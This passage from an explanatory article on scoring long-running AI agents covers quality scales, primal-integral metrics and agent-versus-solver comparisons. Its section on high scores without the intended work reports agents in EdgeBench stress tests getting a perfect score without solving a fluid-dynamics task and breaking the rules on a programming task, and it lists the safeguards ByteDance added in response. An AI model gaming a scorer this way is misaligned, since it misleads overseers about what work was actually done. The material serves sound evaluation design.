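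For most tasks without a known optimum, the quality scale sets the best initial observation at 0 and the final result of a standard statistical optimizer at 0.6. For better results, quality approaches 1 without reaching it. An agent that improves twice as much as the optimizer gets 0.91, and one that improves three times as much gets 0.98. The scale avoids the hard cap on AutoLab's linear tasks but leaves little room to separate very strong agents.

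A run can also score well when the agent works for only part of it. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues had an agent start the search and TuRBO, a conventional optimization program, finish it. This combination scored 0.570, compared with 0.569 for an agent that continued to the end and 0.475 for TuRBO alone. On this small set of tasks, the agent's early choices were valuable, but a fixed program could do the later work just as well.

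Similar averages can also hide large differences on individual tasks. On a set of five tasks, GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.591 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 0.584, but Astra scored much higher on tuning a database (0.501 vs. 0.299) and much lower on designing a molecule (0.642 vs. 0.823).

Whole-run scores come from the same idea as the primal integral in the MIPfeas solver benchmark. Rascoussier, Billot and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime Solver Evaluation with a Normalized Signed Primal Integral*, tested a version of it on 8,800 runs of routing programs. Theirs replaces the ordinary percentage gap with

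(z − z*) / (z + z*)

where z is the length of the current route and z* is that of a reference route. A run without a valid route counts as 1, and a route 5% longer than the reference counts as about 0.024. A route shorter than the reference gets a negative value, so the score can keep improving after a solver beats the best known solution.

They found 12 comparisons in which programs had similar whole-run scores but clearly different final results or chances of reaching a target. They therefore recommend publishing the whole-run score with the final gap, the average curve and the share of runs that have reached the target by each moment. They also warn that a five-minute score and a one-hour score measure different things, even on the same scale. When they replaced 54 of the 212 reference routes with better solutions, every negative score disappeared, although the order of the programs stayed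 the same. A benchmark meant to compare this year's agents with next year's should therefore keep the old references and state which version was used.

### High scores without the intended work

A long run gives an agent more chances to find ways of raising its score without doing the task as intended, so the highest-scoring solution may not be a valid one. ByteDance looked for such cases in stress tests while developing *EdgeBench*. On a fluid-dynamics task, one agent got a perfect score of 1.000 without solving the problem, while the best physics-based solution scored 0.165. On a programming task, an agent that broke the intended rules scored 0.980, while the best legitimate attempt scored 0.121.

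Other high scores were due to luck or overfitting. A program for playing a computer game scored as high as 1,501 over 311 submissions but averaged 484. A controller for a simulated walking robot scored 301.5 with the judge but averaged about 12 over 100 local trials.

These cases come from development and are not part of the published results. ByteDance revised or removed the affected tasks and added several safeguards:

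- separate containers for the agent and the hidden tests
- limits on how many versions an agent can submit and how often
- less detailed feedback where it might reveal the answers
- several hidden random starting conditions for tasks that involve chance
- integrity checks on all the files an agent can change
- no internet access on tasks with public data or solutions

ByteDance says that these measures don't stop every attack. Preventing attacks also conflicts with measuring learning, because an agent needs informative feedback to learn, and informative feedback reveals more about the hidden tests. MLE-bench avoids the problem by returning no test scores during the run. EdgeBench may return hundreds, and Blum and Hardt showed that a score can drift furthest from true performance in that situation.

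This also affects the restart experiment. In an unbroken run, the agent keeps what it learns about both the judge and the task, while in a short run it loses both after two hours. Some of the 6.9 points could therefore come from tuning to the hidden tests. ByteDance could check this by scoring the best version from each condition once on new tests that gave neither agent any feedback, as AtCoder does after its long contests.
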